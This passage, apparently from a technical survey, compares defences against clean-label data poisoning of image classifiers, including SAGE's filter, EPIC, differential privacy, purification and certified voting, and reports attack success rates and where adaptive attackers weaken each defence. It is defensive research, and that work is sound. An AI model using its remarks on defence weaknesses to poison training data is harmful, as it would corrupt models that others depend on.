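|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8.4% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 66% | 55% | 4.2% |
| Gradient matching | 48% | 66% | 4.0% |

With the new filter, average test accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of training on clean data.

The large budget helps explain why Deep k-NN did badly. A budget of 14 per cent of 500 images allows 70 poisons, more than the 50 clean images in the target's class. To outvote 70 poisons, $k$ must exceed 140, but Peri and colleagues advise against values above twice the class size, or 100 in this case. Deep k-NN generally worked at lower budgets in the same study.

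The filter's success against gradient matching is compatible with the near-chance result of Geiping and colleagues, because gradient matching has much the same effect as feature matching when the victim trains only the last layer. De Gaspari and colleagues found that its effective poisons did overlap with the target's class. Their filter needs a pretrained extractor, so it does not yet apply to training from scratch. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the extractor, data and training procedure, but tested only standard attacks, which are not adapted to the filter.

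### Two known poisons as a reference

The defence in *SAGE* does not ask whether an image lies in the wrong class. It asks whether the image looks more like known poisons than like known clean images. On CIFAR-10, the defender starts with 22 verified examples, two clean ones from each class and two poisons. A feature extractor trained on other data, CIFAR-100, compares every remaining image with them:

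$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s(x,x_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s(x,x_j)}}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, and $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean example. The constant $\tau$ sets how much more weight the most similar examples receive. The defender removes an image when $\hat g(x)$ is at least 0.5. Because the clean examples outnumber the poisons ten to one, this threshold requires the average weight on the poisons to be at least ten times that on the clean examples.

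The filter found, on average, at least 480 of 500 poisons for each of feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, while removing less than 2% of the training set. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope then never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so even a rate of zero has a 95% confidence interval that reaches 17%. On TinyImageNet, the filter found only half of the Bullseye Polytope poisons, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

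The gradient-matching result shows that these poisons share a trace in feature space, but not the one Deep k-NN tests for. The extractor may have preserved this trace because it was never trained on the poisons and so did not learn to represent them as ordinary members of their class.

The defence's effect on the attack's success rate is harder to judge than the number of poisons it found. For networks trained from scratch, accuracy fell from 95% to about 90%, although the filter removed fewer than 900 of 50,000 images. The same paper tested another filter, Meta-Sift, which removed 1,000 images and caught at most 59 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons. Accuracy fell to about 89%, and the attack's success rate dropped from between 75% and 100% to between 20% and 60%. Removing so few images can hardly explain those changes, so the defended networks may have trained differently from the undefended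 ones. If so, the Meta-Sift results are a better baseline than the undefended ones, though *SAGE*'s defence still does much better than Meta-Sift.

The defence's main drawback is that the defender must find two poisons. *SAGE* cites a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. If poisons make up 1% of the data and an inspector recognises 14% of them, finding two takes about 1,400 inspections on average. A defender investigating a known incident may have better leads. The paper discusses attackers who know of the defence but leaves experiments on them to future work. It also does not test what happens if the verified clean examples include a poison.

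### Limiting the influence of one example

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the outcome of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be training sets that differ in one example, $T$ the randomised training procedure and $S$ any set of possible trained networks. Leaving out a small additive term, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[T(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{q}\,\Pr[T(D')\in S]$$

where a smaller $q$ gives stronger protection. To apply this to poisoning, let $S$ be the networks that give the target the adversarial label. One poison can then multiply the probability of that error by at most $e^q$, and $P$ poisons by at most $e^{Pq}$. If an unpoisoned network makes the error 0.7% of the time and $q=1$, the limit is 1.9% for one poison and 38% for four. For five, it exceeds 100% and says nothing. A useful guarantee against 500 poisons would need a $q$ of less than 0.01.

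Differentially private training usually shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, averages the gradients and adds random noise. Geiping and colleagues shortened only the average gradient of each batch, which takes less computation but does not limit any single example's influence. Their experiment therefore measured the practical effect of noise, without the formal privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training data poisoned and perturbations bounded by 16, pushing the success rate of gradient matching below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

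In another test, the attacker knew how much noise the victim would add. Few tests of any of these defences assume such an informed attacker. The informed attacker did better, so the defence protects less than the first test suggests.

### Dropping and imitating poisons during training

Yang and colleagues designed EPIC (Effective Poison Identification) to target the roughly 8% of gradient-matching poisons that the attack needs when the victim trains from scratch. They report that the gradients of these poisons move away from those of their own class early in training, but do not come close to one another. EPIC removes images with such isolated gradients.

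After a few epochs of ordinary training, the defender approximates each image's gradient by the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's input. Within each class, the defender selects 10% to 30% of the images as a representative set, chosen so that their gradients lie as close as possible to those of the rest. The defender then assigns every other image to the representative with the nearest gradient and drops any representative that has no other image assigned to it. The process repeats every few epochs.

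*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* takes a different approach, adapting adversarial training to poisoning. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), the defender creates poisons during training and adds them to the batches, so that the network learns not to respond to such perturbations. Yang and colleagues compared this with EPIC and other defences against gradient matching, using 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8 and training for 40 epochs:

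| Defence | Attack success rate | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | 145 min |
| Noisy training | 2% | 70.3% | 16 min |
| Simulated poisons, medium setting | 1% | 90.7% | 122 min |
| EPIC, 10% representatives | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min |

EPIC and simulated poisons protect about equally well here, but EPIC takes much less time. With 200 epochs of training, the attack became stronger, succeeding 45% of the time against an undefended model. EPIC reduced this to 2.3%, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. On frozen features, EPIC reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1% and that of feature collision from 40% to 0%, without reducing accuracy.

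Later tests of EPIC are less favourable. For victims trained from scratch, *SAGE* reports that EPIC removed about 40% of CIFAR-10 but fewer than 60 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons. Removing that many images at random would have caught about 200. The removed poisons could have included most of the effective ones, which would number 40 if 8% of the poisons were effective, but *SAGE* did not check this. Attack success rates fell to between 5% and 10%, possibly in part because the victims trained on so much less data.

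De Gaspari and colleagues found that EPIC, which removes training images, stopped every attack in their small frozen-feature setting, but even its mildest configuration reduced accuracy from 89% to between 70% and 74%. Yang and colleagues had tested EPIC with the last layer trained on all 50,000 images, where removing some does less harm.

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but their gradient-matching tests use poisoned datasets that the attack's creators had already published, so no attack in the table was prepared for any of the listed defences. They discuss how an attacker might respond to EPIC and leave part of that question for future work. They also prove a result about how closely the training loss under EPIC follows that of normal training, but this does not guarantee that an attack fails.

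### Changing the pixels before training

A defender who cannot find the poisons can alter all the images to try to destroy the perturbations. "Friendly" noise, a method from 2022, changes each image as much as possible without changing what the network predicts for it, and adds random noise. Purification instead redraws each image with a generative model.

The purifier in *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) encodes an image as a grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned ones, and turns the result back into an image. A perturbation disappears if it is too weak to change which learned vector is nearest. This coarse code also loses detail, and the rebuilt images were noticeably blurry when the method relied on it alone. The purifier used for the main results has 300 million parameters. It trains on the same poisoned data as the classifier, so the defender doesn't need a clean dataset.

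The tests used CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network and a 1% budget. After purification, gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope both had a success rate of 0%, and accuracy stayed above 91%. With friendly noise, the success rate was 0% for gradient matching and 8% for Bullseye Polytope. In the same comparison, success rates with EPIC ranged from 10% to 42% across three attacks, one of which was a trigger backdoor.

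Ordinary JPEG compression did almost as well as purification, keeping attack success rates to at most 1.8%. This suggests that the standard attacks are fragile and makes the purifier's perfect score less impressive. Data augmentation weakened gradient matching considerably until the attacker anticipated it, so results against unprepared attackers may also overstate the protection from compression and purification.

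### Guarantees by voting and by noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a prediction, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

In the partition-and-vote method of Levine and Feizi, the defender divides the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each and lets the networks vote. Suppose nine networks classify the target, and seven vote "bird" and two "dog". An altered image belongs to one part and can change at most one vote. After two alterations the vote is at worst five to four for "bird", and only a third could make "dog" win. In general, with $v_1$ votes for the winner and $v_2$ for the runner-up, the prediction is safe against

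$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

altered images. This assumes that changing an image's pixels cannot move it to a different part. Otherwise one alteration can affect two votes, and the guarantee covers about half as many.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so it also covers label flipping and visible overlays. However, each network trains on little data. With 50 networks, each trains on 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and even a unanimous vote is certified against only 24 altered images, or 0.05% of the set. Certifying a prediction against 500 altered images, or 1% of the set, would require a lead of at least 1,001 votes, and so at least that many networks. Each would then have fewer than 50 training images, about five per class, and would be far less accurate than one trained on the whole set. Yang and colleagues include ensembles among the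 methods that often reduce accuracy substantially.

Clean-label poisons have to be small, and a noise-based certificate exploits this. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of every training image, trains a network, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and combines the networks' predictions by vote. Cleaning the noisy images with a denoising model before training improves accuracy and does not weaken the guarantee, as long as the denoising model is given only the noisy images.

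Let $p$ be the probability that a network trained this way gives the target the winning label, and $r$ the Euclidean length of all the attacker's pixel changes taken together as one vector. By a standard result on randomised smoothing, the winner cannot change if

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, the defender has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of networks.

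The usual poison budgets far exceed what this guarantee covers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8 gives a perturbation of length $8\sqrt{3072} \approx 443$. For 500 such poisons, $r$ is about 9,900. Even with $p=0.99$, $\sigma$ would have to exceed 4,200 on a scale of 0 to 255. At $\sigma = 64$, which is already heavy noise, the limit on $r$ is 149, enough to cover one poison with a bound of 2 but not one with a bound of 8. A denoiser may stop many more attacks in practice, but the certificate does not prove this. *PUREVQ-GAN*'s purification does not rely on such noise, and its results are only empirical.

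### The strongest defences in 2025 and 2026

No published comparison seems to include both purification and the filters from *Have You Poisoned My Data?* and *SAGE*, so no defence is clearly the best. For training from scratch, purification has the best reported figures among the methods that need no verified examples. *SAGE*'s filter comes close, with attack success rates of at most 5% at about 90% accuracy, and it may suit a defender who has already confirmed a few poisons. The two sets of experiments differ too much for a gap of one or two points in accuracy to be meaningful.

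When the victim trains on frozen features, the choice of defence depends on how much data the victim has. With 50 images per class, the class-statistics filter kept nearly all the accuracy, while EPIC lost at least 15 points. With all of CIFAR-10, *SAGE*'s filter stopped every feature-matching attack, and the model's accuracy was 93% to 94%. EPIC kept slightly more accuracy, but Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in up to 15% of trials.

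All these figures come from standard attacks on a limited number of targets, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* shows how much success can vary between targets. None of these studies tested MetaPoison or influence-guided poisons, so the evidence covers only two of the four rules.
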